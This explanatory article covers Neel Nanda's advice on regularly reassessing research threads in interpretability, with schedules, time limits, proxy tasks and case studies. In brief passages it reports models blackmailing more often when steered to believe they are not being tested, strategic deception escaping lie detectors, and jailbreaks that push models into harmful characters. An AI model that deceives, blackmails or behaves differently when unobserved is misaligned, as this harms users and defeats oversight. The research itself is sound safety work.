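# Neel Nanda's advice to zoom out regularly and reprioritize research threads

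## The advice and the research process it belongs to

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends "zooming out", in which researchers stop work at set times and ask whether the thread they are on is still the best use of their time. If it is not, they should drop it early. A thread is one line of work, within a project or across several, such as a hypothesis, a method or an odd result that someone is investigating.

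Stated that simply, the advice is hard to disagree with and not much help. Nanda ties it to the stage a project has reached and to goals the researcher has written down. He worked it out while supervising many beginners on short projects. MATS, the mentoring programme where he does most of this supervising, puts the number he has supervised at about 60 on *Neel Nanda*, its page introducing him to applicants. In a 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, he listed 50 junior researchers mentored, more than 30 MATS papers supervised, and 15 papers at top conferences over the previous three years. By then, seven of his former mentees were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

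These are Nanda's own figures, and he is highly selective. For the cohort he was then recruiting, he planned to give about 32 applicants a five-week trial and about eight of them a full place. People who get through that would probably publish something under most supervisors, so the tally is weak evidence of whether this advice works. It does show that he has a lot of experience to base the advice on, since he has watched dozens of beginners decide what to do next, week after week, and has seen many threads fail.

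### The field, the programme and the texts

A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers. These numbers include weights, which stay fixed after training, and activations, which change with each input. Most machine learning research studies only the inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability uses the weights and activations to explain why the network behaves as it does. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

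Many of them hoped at first to reverse-engineer whole networks. During 2025, Nanda's team moved away from that aim towards narrower problems with a clear use in making AI safe, and Anthropic's team has since done much the same. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift over the past year from a long-term attempt to understand models fully to work that should help safety research immediately or within about 18 months. So whole teams in this field have recently asked the question that Nanda wants individual researchers to ask every day.

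MATS is a nonprofit that runs a funded 12-week fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance, in which each fellow does research under an experienced mentor. According to MATS, the summer 2026 programme was its largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and fellows who do well can apply for a six- to twelve-month extension. Nanda's fellows work in pairs and try to write a paper. Twelve weeks is not long to write one, and a month on the wrong thread uses up a third of that time.

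Nanda gives the advice in three main texts. The earliest is a sequence of four blog posts on how he does research. The first post, *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), appeared on 26 April 2025 and describes the stages of a project. *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) appeared the next day. It describes the habits of mind a researcher needs throughout a project and argues for zooming out. The other two posts cover research taste and writing papers.

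In September 2025, Nanda published a long guide for people who want to become interpretability researchers. It covers topics from linear algebra to cold emails, and turns the general advice into a numerical timetable. The last of the three texts, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), has eight authors and addresses working researchers. Published on 1 December 2025, it explains why the DeepMind team changed direction and urges others to follow. It applies the advice to a team's choice of projects, with a time limit on open-ended exploration and an objective test at the end. It also applies the advice to the team's own past work. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activations into parts that a person can interpret. Nanda and colleagues now think they made significant tactical errors and learned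 much more slowly than they could have.

### Four stages and what each is for

For Nanda, "the best use of your time" depends on your goal, which changes with the stage of the project. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he divides a project into four stages and gives each a north star, the goal by which a researcher should judge every action.

- **Ideation** is the choice of a problem, and its north star is to find a fruitful one. This can take a long search, or no time at all if a mentor hands one over.
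- **Exploration** comes before there is a clear hypothesis, and often before there is a clear question. The north star is to gain information. Nanda also speaks of gaining "surface area" on a problem, by which he means the knowledge and intuition that build up from handling it.
- **Understanding** starts once the researcher can write a hypothesis down and say what evidence would count for or against it. The north star is enough evidence to convince oneself that the hypothesis is true or false.
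- **Distillation** is the work of compressing the findings into a few rigorous claims and communicating them. The bar is higher here, because the evidence now has to persuade a sceptical outsider.

Projects can also return to earlier stages. Nanda considers it normal for a researcher who finds an anomaly while testing a hypothesis to go back to exploring for a few days.

The same experiment can be worth doing in one stage and not in the next. Nanda's example of an exploratory question is what changes inside a language model when it is fine-tuned for chat. His example of a hypothesis for the understanding stage is that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the special marker that closes the user's turn. Spending an afternoon looking at a model's activations word by word on a single prompt might be worth doing to explore the question, but not to test the hypothesis.

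During exploration that is worth doing, because it takes only an afternoon and can turn up things nobody had thought to look for, such as a burst of activity at the closing marker. Nanda is happy for people to study one prompt in depth at this stage. They may come to believe something false, but they will soon find out as long as they keep getting varied information.

Once the researcher has written down a hypothesis, the same afternoon's work is of little use. The researcher has probably picked a prompt on which the effect looks good. More activity at the marker would fit the hypothesis, but it would fit equally well with the model reading the user's words directly and producing the marker's activity as a by-product. To tell these apart, the researcher could copy the marker's activations from one prompt into a run on another, see whether the model's answer changes to match, and repeat this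 over many prompts. Nanda wants the prompts at this stage to be a random sample, since people easily cherry-pick without meaning to. He makes one exception, for hypotheses of the form "there is at least one case of this", where a single good case is enough evidence.

The question to ask when zooming out depends on the stage. During exploration it is "am I getting enough information per unit time?", and during understanding it is "what am I learning and is it relevant?" Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck early on because they mistake exploration for understanding. They believe they should have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they have neither, though this is normal during exploration. Judging the project by the wrong stage's question could lead them to abandon it when it is going well.

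### Why people need a prompt, and what they should check against

Nanda admits that all this sounds obvious, but he argues in *My Research Process* that people still fail to do it. A better idea is often very easy to think of, but by default nothing prompts anyone to think of one. Research tends to produce an obvious next step, such as fixing a bug, making another plot, or checking a half-finished run, and this keeps the researcher on the current thread. The remedy is to make time to ask, "do I endorse what I'm doing, and could I be doing something better?"

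Time for prioritising has to be separate from time for executing, because Nanda regards them as different mental modes that people should not attempt together. A researcher who constantly doubts the plan will carry it out badly. Nanda also warns that people who switch all the time without exploring anything properly will learn nothing.

He also writes down his goals, in three tiers, so that he has something to check his work against. The goal is the overall aim of the project, over months. The sub-goal is the aim of the current part of the project, over weeks. The objective is the next concrete outcome the researcher wants, within days.

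A real project shows how these fit together. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, working under Nanda's supervision at MATS, wanted to know what a language model learns when its developers train it to reason at length before answering. Nanda and colleagues tell the story in a tidied-up form and do not sort it into tiers, but it sorts easily enough:

| Tier | Span | In this project |
|---|---|---|
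| Goal | Months | Understand what a model learns in reasoning training |
| Sub-goal | Weeks | Find out where the reasoning model departs from the base model it grew out of, and why |
| Objective | Days | Measure, word by word, how far the two models' predictions differ on text the reasoning model wrote |

The measurement showed that the models mostly agreed. They differed greatly in only a few places, notably at the start of sentences where the reasoning model backtracked, often with the word "Wait". When "Wait" was already written, the base model could backtrack decently. This led to the hypothesis that the base model can already backtrack but does not do so at the right times. Venhoff and Arcuschin then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

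After the first measurement came in, a careful researcher might well have spent two weeks checking whether another way of comparing the two models was better. Nanda and colleagues remark that comparing the methods was not very important here, because the project's contribution was an insight about reasoning training and not a method for comparing models. Someone looking only at the objective could easily miss that, but the line above it in the table makes it clear.

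Nanda also recommends writing a plan, at least for the current stage, with an estimate of how long each step will take. He would not normally spend more than a few hours on it and expects to deviate from it a good deal. Writing the plan is useful mainly because it makes people notice unnecessary steps.

### A slow skill to learn

Nanda sorts research skills by how soon a learner gets feedback on them. Feedback takes minutes to hours for writing and debugging an experiment or reading a single result correctly, and days for exploring without getting stuck or writing up work with basic competence. It takes weeks for choosing the next experiment, knowing when to change approach (trying a new method or angle on the same problem), and knowing when to pivot (leaving a problem or project for another one). For coming up with good research ideas, it takes months.

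Broken code usually fails within minutes, but a researcher can't judge a decision to pivot until the new thread has had a week or two to produce something, and even then never learns what the old thread would have yielded. Someone who faces this decision every two weeks will make it six times in a 12-week fellowship, while debugging code hundreds of times. In the *My Research Process* post on research taste, Nanda counts the sense of when to dig deeper and when to move on as part of that taste, the set of intuitions that experienced researchers rely on. Such skills are slow to gain, but Nanda points out to applicants that they take very little time to use. A supervisor can therefore use them on a researcher's behalf in a short weekly meeting.

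Nanda tells novices not to worry about taste and to begin with the skills that give quick feedback, spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They should "cheat" on the choice of problem by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. After each project, they should spend at least an hour reviewing what worked and what they would do differently. On later, longer projects, he suggests they write down why they think an experiment is the right choice, so that they can check afterward whether it was. Those with a mentor can predict the mentor's answers before a meeting and compare, which gives them feedback on their judgement every week without waiting for a project to fail.

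The advice is awkward for beginners because it asks them to stop regularly and make exactly the judgement that Nanda says they will be slow to learn. His partial answer is that much of the gain comes from catching basic mistakes, which requires the habit of looking but no great taste. He adds that a bad decision does little harm early on, because most of the value of a beginner's project is in what they learn from it. The numerical rules in the September guide also help, since a beginner can follow a rule about hours without a feel for which threads are promising.

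Nanda does not claim that his way of doing research is definitive. He writes in *How I Think About My Research Process* that the account is heavily shaped by his own subjective experience and may not generalise. He wrote it for interpretability researchers and hopes that it is useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops, "and possibly even beyond that". Short feedback loops matter because they affect what an afternoon without learning anything means. Nanda thinks someone exploring a model should be making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick to run, so such an afternoon means dozens of failed attempts. A biologist waiting on a cell culture, or an engineer whose training run takes a week, may learn nothing in an afternoon simply because the results are not in yet.

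## How often to check, and when to change course

Nanda's timetable has short intervals because he wrote it for research in which most experiments finish within minutes. It combines advice from the April 2025 posts and the September guide, and he wrote different parts for different readers. The table lists the check-ins from the shortest interval to the longest. A sprint is one or two weeks that a researcher spends on one project, ending with a decision.

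| When | What to do | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Before any experiment of more than 30 minutes | Brainstorm alternatives, and ask whether this is the fastest way to learn something | Beginners on their first mini-projects |
| Every hour or two | When a timer goes off, ask whether the work is making progress | People exploring in larger projects |
| At least once a day | Check that the current work is the top priority | All researchers |
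| At least once a week | Hold a longer review | All researchers |
| At the end of each one- to two-week sprint | Review the sprint, then continue or pivot, with pivoting as the default | People working up to full projects |
| At least every six months | Look seriously at other opportunities and apply for some | PhD students |

Nanda usually suggests five minutes for a brainstorm. A check of that length before a 30-minute experiment makes up for the time it takes if it prevents one such experiment in six. But an hourly check can only catch small problems, such as time spent adjusting the colours of a plot. There is little point in asking every hour whether the project is worth doing, because hardly any new evidence has come in since the last check.

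In the weekly review, researchers ask what their goal is and how much progress they have made. They work out what took up most of their time and what slowed them down. They also go over their mistakes and look for a change in how they work that would prevent a repeat. They ask what confuses them and whether they have overlooked anything. The review can reveal problems that the shorter checks miss. For example, someone who spent three days on a side result may have made progress every hour, and will only see the problem when they compare those three days with the goal.

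The sprint ends with a post-mortem of an hour or two, in which the researcher goes over what they learned, which skills improved and what they would do differently. They then decide whether to continue or pivot. Pivoting is the default, so they need a reason to continue. Nanda expects projects at this stage to fail often, and he wants to keep people from getting stuck in one they can't bear to give up. Eventually a sprint goes well enough to justify another, and Nanda expects people to move into longer projects this way.

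Nanda's test for staying with a project is whether it feels truly promising, but he warns elsewhere in the same guide that novices often become confident in their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones. A beginner's enthusiasm at the end of a two-week sprint is therefore weak evidence that the project is promising, and a list of what they learned is probably a better guide. Nanda doesn't mind if people get this wrong once or twice, because he thinks it is often a good lesson to chase an idea that seems certain to be great and find out that it isn't.

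The six-monthly check concerns a career rather than a research thread, but Nanda reasons about it the same way. He told Wiblin that a PhD is an environment for learning, and that students should leave early if something better comes along. He had recently persuaded Josh Engels to drop out of an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team, and he admits he is biased about whether that was right. He does tell students to consider the downsides of switching, which can be smaller than they look because many students can take a year's leave of absence and go back.

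### Two hours, five hours, two days

Apart from the schedule, Nanda sets limits on how long people should go on without learning anything. These limits date from September 2025.

In a first mini-project, which lasts one to five days, the limit is two hours, after which the beginner should change approach. If two or three approaches are dead ends, it is fine to pick another problem. At two hours each, those attempts take four to six hours, so a beginner may drop a problem on the day they started it.

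In larger projects, Nanda says people should probably try a different approach if they have learned nothing new in more than five hours, and seriously consider a pivot to something else after more than two days. He sometimes uses "pivot" for both kinds of change, so the five-hour limit is easy to misread as a reason to leave the project.

Nanda doesn't explain why beginners get the shorter limit, but their shorter projects account for much of the difference. Two hours is a quarter of a one-day project, while five hours is about a sixteenth of a two-week sprint. Beginners also have less to lose by changing course. He tells them that their first project was probably a bad choice and that they should move on once they are learning less from it.

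All three limits assume quick experiments. In a slower field, researchers would do better to count results than hours.

Changing approach is easier for people who have a stock of other things to try. Nanda's list for someone who is stuck includes:

- reading the model's outputs or its written reasoning
- changing the prompt
- reading examples from the dataset
- training a simple classifier on the activations, to see whether the model represents some concept
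- adding a direction to the activations, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

He also suggests spending five minutes listing things to be curious about, or possible explanations for whatever is confusing. If the problem is a lack of background knowledge, it is fine to stop for half a day and learn it.

All of these limits depend on what counts as learning something new, which Nanda leaves open. It would be sensible to count an experiment that rules out a favourite explanation. But if every new fact counts, the limits can miss a rabbit hole (a thread that absorbs a lot of time and yields little towards the goal), because people in one often keep learning about an odd result that doesn't matter and never go two hours without finding something new. The limits are good for noticing when someone is stuck, but to notice a rabbit hole, the researcher has to use the daily and weekly checks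 to compare the work with their written goals.

### Information per unit time, and failing fast

Nanda wants people who are exploring to choose their next experiment by how much information it is likely to give per unit of time, and the hour limits are a rough substitute for that rate. He doesn't say how to measure information, but the measure needn't be exact. One workable method is to guess how likely each experiment is to change the plan and divide by how long it will take.

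Suppose an hour spent reading a model's answers has a 30% chance of changing the plan, while a training run that takes two working days has a 90% chance. Averaged over 16 working hours, the run's chance is about 6% per hour, compared with 30% for the reading. The researcher should read the answers first, even though the run is three times as likely to change the plan.

Early in a project, researchers can rarely tell which experiments will be useful, but they can usually estimate how long each will take, so they should mostly try the quick ones first. Nanda tests his code on a small model before running it on the one he cares about, and trains on a little data to see whether there is any effect. By the distillation stage, researchers may know enough to commit to a slow experiment that will settle the question. Nanda also points readers to an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher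 at Berkeley, who uses a similar idea to decide the order of a project's tasks.

Nanda counts weeks or months spent on a failed direction among the biggest wastes of time in research, so he asks himself how he could find out as quickly as possible whether a direction is doomed. If he has a hypothesis, he looks for a prediction he can confidently draw from it, and if he is still exploring, he looks for the assumption that makes the area interesting. Then he thinks of the quickest and crudest experiment that could prove that prediction or assumption wrong.

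Suppose a researcher thinks that chat models store a summary at the closing marker. If a model relies on that summary, its answers should get worse when it can't read from the marker. The researcher could test this in an afternoon by blocking that access on a dozen prompts and reading the answers, before spending two weeks on a large dataset. If the answers don't change, the hypothesis is doubtful.

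The hypothesis might still be true. The code could have a bug, or the model could have fallen back on reading the user's words directly. Crude experiments give wrong answers fairly often, so it makes sense to follow Nanda's advice and run several from different angles instead of relying on one. He accepts that people who hurry can write sloppy code and lose more time to bugs than they saved. He says most of the gain in speed should come from choosing better experiments, and admits that the balance is hard to find.

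Nanda explained the reason for this advice in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said that a researcher could be doing many things, and most of them are not fruitful. If he is right, most new threads fail, and a researcher's output depends heavily on how long each failure takes. His team aims to give open-ended exploration two weeks before it has to show results.

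### Planning and executing at different times

Someone who follows Nanda's whole schedule will question their work several times a day. He advises doing this only at set times and, between them, carrying out the plan without worrying about whether it is the best one. He suggests keeping to the schedule with pomodoros, which are fixed stretches of work, usually 25 minutes, with breaks between them.

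Besides helping concentration, waiting for the timer lets a researcher decide in a calmer mood and with slightly more evidence. Doubts about a plan tend to come when the work is going badly, for instance an hour into a stubborn bug, when almost any other thread looks more attractive. The wait is short enough that little is lost if the doubt was justified. Nanda makes an exception for people who notice that they are stuck, distracted or off track, who should stop immediately and take five minutes to think about what else they could be doing.

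Nanda used to be a pure mathematician, and he says he has struggled with acting on uncertain evidence. He thinks researchers have to accept emotionally that they will never know the right next step, and that in practice no such step exists. They make a best guess, act on it, and watch for signs that it is no longer the best option. Fixed check-ins make this easier, because a guess only has to hold until the next check-in.

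Experienced people may need the timer less. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda writes that exploration should eventually feel like play, with researchers following their curiosity and zooming out when they get bored. But that takes well-calibrated intuitions, and he tells beginners not to worry about it yet. He thinks it is worth checking for rabbit holes now and then even with those intuitions.

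### The cost of leaving too early

Nanda warns against constantly switching threads, partly because each new one takes effort to start. Someone who does many things superficially will also find that none of them is interesting, and beginners who flit between ideas never learn how to get unstuck.

A made-up example, with numbers that are not Nanda's, shows roughly how much is at stake. A researcher works in two-day spells. In each spell, a good thread yields something new with probability 0.6 and a bad thread with probability 0.1. Five spells fill the ten working days of a two-week sprint.

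Suppose the researcher treats the two-day limit as a strict rule and drops every thread at its first unproductive spell. A good thread then survives the sprint only if all five spells are productive, which happens about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078).

Now suppose the researcher decides just once, after five spells, and drops the thread if at most one of them was productive. There are two ways to lose a good thread:

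- No spell was productive, with probability 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010.
- Exactly one was, with probability 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.077. The 5 is there because it could be any of the five spells.

These probabilities add up to 0.087, so the researcher loses about 9% of good threads. A bad thread survives if two or more of its spells were productive, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08, so the researcher keeps about 8% of bad threads.

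The patient researcher spends ten days on every bad thread, while the impatient one usually drops it after two. To see whether the extra time is worthwhile, suppose that one thread in five is good and the researcher starts 100 of them. Dropping each thread at its first barren spell takes about 270 days in total and keeps one or two good threads, or 174 days per good thread kept. Deciding once takes 1,000 days and keeps 18 good threads, at 55 days each. The table also includes a compromise, dropping a thread after two barren spells in a row. Its last column assumes that the researcher needs two extra days to get started on each new thread.

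| Rule | Good threads kept | Bad threads kept | Days per good thread kept | With two days' start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after one barren spell | 8% | Almost none | 174 | 302 |
| Drop after two in a row | 57% | 1% | 48 | 65 |
| Decide once, after five spells | 91% | 8% | 55 | 66 |

Leaving a thread at the first barren spell is by far the worst of these rules, because even a good thread has a barren spell 40% of the time. This supports using the short checks to change approach and the end of the sprint to pivot. Changing approach too early wastes a few hours, but a researcher who pivots too early may lose the thread for good.

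The case for always waiting until the end of the sprint is weaker. Dropping a thread after two unproductive spells in a row does slightly better than waiting when starting a new thread takes no time, and about equally well when it takes two days. Someone with plenty of other ideas could reasonably leave after four unproductive days, but someone with only one good problem should wait, because they should care more about the share of good threads kept.

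Unlike the spells in the example, real ones also aren't independent, because a single bug or unsuitable method can spoil several in a row on a good thread. A run of unproductive spells is therefore weaker evidence against a thread than it is in the example, which is another reason to change approach before giving up.

### People who need the opposite advice

Nanda also warns that the same advice won't suit everyone. People who tend to disappear into rabbit holes should practise dropping threads sooner. Other people have the opposite problem, analysis paralysis, and hold out for a perfect opportunity that doesn't exist, so they never properly start. More frequent checks could make the second group worse, since each check is another chance to wonder whether something better is available. They would probably do better to pick something adequate, work on it for a whole sprint, and leave most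 of the questions until the sprint ends.

Nanda thinks readers probably know which way they tend to err, and tells them to take the advice that fits and ignore the rest. This may be too optimistic about people in rabbit holes. He recommends regular check-ins because people overlook better options when nothing prompts them to look, and those people may well not notice their tendency to get stuck either.

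A written record would be more reliable. Nanda already recommends logging time with a tracking tool for a day or two to find inefficiencies. Kept for a few weeks, the same log would show how many threads a person had started and how long each lasted. Someone who finds nine threads in three weeks should probably ignore the default of pivoting and stay with the next thread until the sprint is over.

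## Time limits and outside checks in supervised projects

People in a rabbit hole often can't tell that they are in one, so Nanda's team at DeepMind doesn't leave the decision to their own sense of how things are going. It limits how long an exploratory project can run before it must pass an objective test, and it recommends talking to someone outside the project when the time is up. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the procedure for projects that researchers begin out of curiosity, with no set task:

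1. Start in a setting where useful discoveries are likely, such as reasoning models or real cases of a model deceiving people. The team is wary of free exploration in tiny models, or in models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, because it may turn up quirks that don't carry over to the most capable models.
2. Fix the length of the time-box in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and accepts that slow or expensive experiments need longer.
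3. Follow your curiosity freely until then, but resurface at least once every few days to ask what the big idea is and which threads look most promising.
4. By the end of the two weeks, have a good signal on whether the direction is working. If there are no signs of life, drop it.
5. If there are, look for a proxy task, meaning an objective task, possible on today's models, that shows whether the work is advancing its north star.
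6. If a genuine effort turns up no proxy task, move on to another approach or another project.
7. Anyone who still wants to continue should take one extension at most, and fix its length in advance too.

With a two-week extension, an idea has about a month to pass a test. The team is less strict in its answers to objections at the end of the post, where it says that readers can treat the two weeks as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see progress, as long as they consciously decide to. They can also give one approach two weeks and then try another on the same problem. Someone could spend 12 weeks trying six approaches to one hard problem without breaking the rule, so it limits time on a method much more than time on a problem.

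### What counts as a proxy task

In this procedure, the north star is a safety goal that the whole project serves, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers can't try a method on a future model, so they might instead try to suppress the behaviour in a current model that shows it. The team judges this task by whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress towards the north star.

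In an exploratory project, the researcher can choose the task after making the discovery, and one successful prediction of an intervention's effect can be enough. The team wants that effect to be something other than a fact about interpretability tools. Finding a component that affects the model's output and seems to represent "this is a test" is weak evidence. The evidence is better if adding a direction built from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

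This makes the proxy task an imperfect test for stopping. A researcher who is free to choose the task afterwards, and badly wants to continue, can probably find an intervention that has some effect. The team acknowledges the problem when it describes a project by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two MATS scholars who were studying why models make things up. They found components that seemed to respond to whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. By adjusting these components, they could make the model invent facts, or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. Many arbitrary changes would also disrupt a model's answers, but the team took this result seriously because the search that found the components had not involved refusing to answer.

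A method can also do well on a proxy task without achieving the goal. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception.

The team often recommends that less experienced researchers pick a tentative proxy task at the start, work on it for a few days and then reconsider it. The team did this itself when reading transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and found the work much less productive before it had a north star.

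### The outsider and the mentor

The team wants an outsider at the check to keep the researchers grounded. It explains the risk more fully when it warns that curiosity easily draws researchers into interesting but unimportant problems, and that an idea can be intellectually satisfying without being true. Someone who hasn't just spent two weeks on the idea is less attached to it and will ask what the point is. An appointment with another person is also harder to skip than a note in a calendar. But outsiders know the work less well and could dismiss an early result that deserves more time, so they should probably advise rather than have a veto.

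For MATS scholars, the mentor does much of the zooming out and reprioritizing. Nanda thinks one of the most valuable things he does for his scholars is press them to pivot when a direction isn't working. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting could make. He also challenges scholars' results and points them to work they have missed. He thinks people prone to analysis paralysis benefit from having someone to defer to.

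The value of a mentor's pressure depends on the mentor's judgement, and Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers or have taste that doesn't suit interpretability. A mentor who suggested the idea and will be an author on the paper also has personal reasons to continue the project, so a third person's view may still be useful.

Nanda's MATS stream has time limits of its own, which scholars don't have to set for themselves. These are the ones for the cohort that applied in August 2025:

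| Stage | Time limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Application task | About 12 hours, 20 at most, plus up to two for a summary | About 32 people enter the exploration phase |
| Exploration phase (29 September to 31 October 2025) | Three part-time weeks of preparation, then a two-week sprint in pairs | About eight people get a research place |
| Research phase (5 January to 27 March 2026) | 12 weeks, with a 1.5-hour meeting each week for each pair | A paper, often with an optional extension of three to 12 months |

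Ha (2025) announced in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* that the next cohort's phases would be the same length and size, and that the research phase would run from 1 June to 21 August 2026.

The meetings add up to 18 hours per pair over the research phase. Pairs also get some support by text message, but otherwise a pair that takes a wrong turn just after a meeting may go a week before Nanda hears about it, so they still need to do the hourly and daily checks themselves.

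Nanda awards the research places largely based on the sprint projects. This gives participants a strong reason to drop a failing idea quickly, but also a reason to avoid any question that would take six weeks to produce results. Participants who don't get a place can still continue a thread. In an earlier cohort, Nanda helped eight to ten people who didn't advance past the exploration phase write papers from their sprints.

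### Two projects and a technique

The evidence that these rules work comes mostly from the team's accounts of its own projects. The team chose which MATS projects to describe and calls its histories of them "stylised", meaning simplified. These histories show how the rules apply, but they can't show how often a time limit ends a project that would have succeeded.

Venhoff and Arcuschin's comparison of base and reasoning models started as exploration. They found a testable proxy task only after they began to suspect that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. The task was to recover the reasoning model's performance while using that model as little as possible.

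The finished paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), covers much that the first success left open. It goes beyond backtracking to between five and 15 kinds of reasoning step per model, and tests nine pairs of models. In the hybrid, the base model generates the text. When the base and reasoning models predict different next words, a classifier built from the reasoning model selects the kind of reasoning step needed, and a matching adjustment to the base model's activations produces that step.

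Four of the reasoning models had learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For these, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on mathematics tests, while adjusting only around 5–12% of the tokens (words or parts of words). Another four had learned by imitating reasoning that a different model had written, and for these the hybrid recovered only 11% of the gap. The original hypothesis therefore holds fairly well for models trained by reinforcement learning but badly for those trained by imitation. The first hybrid was a good reason to continue the project, but stopping there would have missed this difference.

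Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang had a clear goal from the start of the fine-tuning project, CAFT, which was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For their proxy task, they trained a model on data in which every example contained such a cue and tried, without changing the data, to stop the model from learning it.

Casademunt and Juang went through several candidate datasets and several methods that failed, including one that removed the part of each training update that pushed the model towards the unwanted concept. The method that finally worked removes the unwanted concepts from the model's activations. It can help prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

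The pair's methods failed one after another, but none of the failures was evidence that the problem was unimportant or impossible. They were reasons to change the approach, though someone who looked only at the methods might have told the pair to pivot. Because the task was fixed, it was easy to tell whether each failure was a problem with the method or a reason to drop the project.

The team worked on sparse autoencoders for months without such a task. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few items from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the activations from those items.

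The team hoped this might lead to an interpretable description of any activation. It says it learned little about whether that would work in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the technique. The team had a measure to improve, which was how closely the rebuilt activations matched the originals for a given number of items. The match got closer, but nobody knew how close it had to be. Nanda said in his December 2025 talk that asking what the technique could do changed things.

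In spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported one such test, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts unlike those used in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work directly on the activations. Because of this and parallel work, the team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simple methods could also match sparse autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer sparse autoencoders rebuild activations with less error, but that this error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

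A two-week limit alone would probably not have saved the team those months, because the team could have pointed to a lower error at almost every check. The case is better evidence for choosing the right test than for setting a deadline. The team still rates the technique highly for finding things nobody was looking for in a model, but it cut back because it thought the results didn't justify the field's effort.

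### A project that took longer

The team's post also contains the best counterexample to its rule. Christina Lu, a MATS scholar working under Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, began with a vague question about the "Assistant", the helpful character that chat models play by default. Lu and her colleagues worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found something interesting. The team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if they had tried to think of proxy tasks from the start.

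In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in the voices of 275 characters and recorded the average activations for each. In all three models, the direction along which the characters' activations differed most ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to roles close to the Assistant, such as consultants and reviewers. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move the models away from the Assistant end.

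That gave Lu and colleagues an objective task. They limited how far the activations could move away from the Assistant end, then tested two of the models on jailbreaks. The jailbreaks in these tests were prompts that get a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. The limit reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

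Under a strict two-week limit with one two-week extension, the project would have had to produce a proxy task after four weeks. The project would have just survived if the aimless period lasted one month, but not if it lasted two. On the looser reading, Lu could have continued for as long as she kept having ideas.

The team gives two reasons why Lindsey's group can safely relax the limits. The group is often among the first to study the internals of a new frontier model and has access to private training data, so it has a high chance of finding something. It also has great research taste. The team doesn't expect either reason to apply to many of its readers.

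The first reason fits this project poorly. The experiments in the finished paper used Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, which anyone can download. The question may have been neglected, but Lu didn't need special access to answer it. The remaining reason is taste, and a scholar can rely on a mentor's taste, as Nanda's own scholars do. So the exception may cover more people than the team suggests, provided they have a very good supervisor. It is impossible to say how many, because nobody has published a count of two-month explorations that found nothing.

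Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during a project, and another of his group's projects shows why. The group steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards believing that it was in real use and not in a test, to see what would happen. The model blackmailed people more often. This was a striking sign that the group had found something important, but increasing blackmail would have been a terrible target. Researchers pursuing it could have made the model worse in general without learning anything about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

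### Objections to putting curiosity on a timer

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that reasoning about impact steers people away from important science. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the biggest breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, while considering only plans that would prove useful within ten years. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work.

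The team anticipated much of this objection in its post. It says the objection might be right, that its members disagree about how much undirected work to do, and that some of the field should do it. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work because they enjoy it, so it wants the next person to shift toward directed work. This advice depends on the team's impression of what everyone else is doing, and the team admits that it finds overcrowding hard to judge.

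Ngo's objection is stronger against the north star than against the proxy task. A physicist with a new theory of motion can predict where a planet will be without knowing what the theory is for, and the team would accept such a prediction as a test. The physicist would find it harder to explain how the work will help with a goal chosen in advance. The time limit is also a problem for theories that take years to produce their first prediction.

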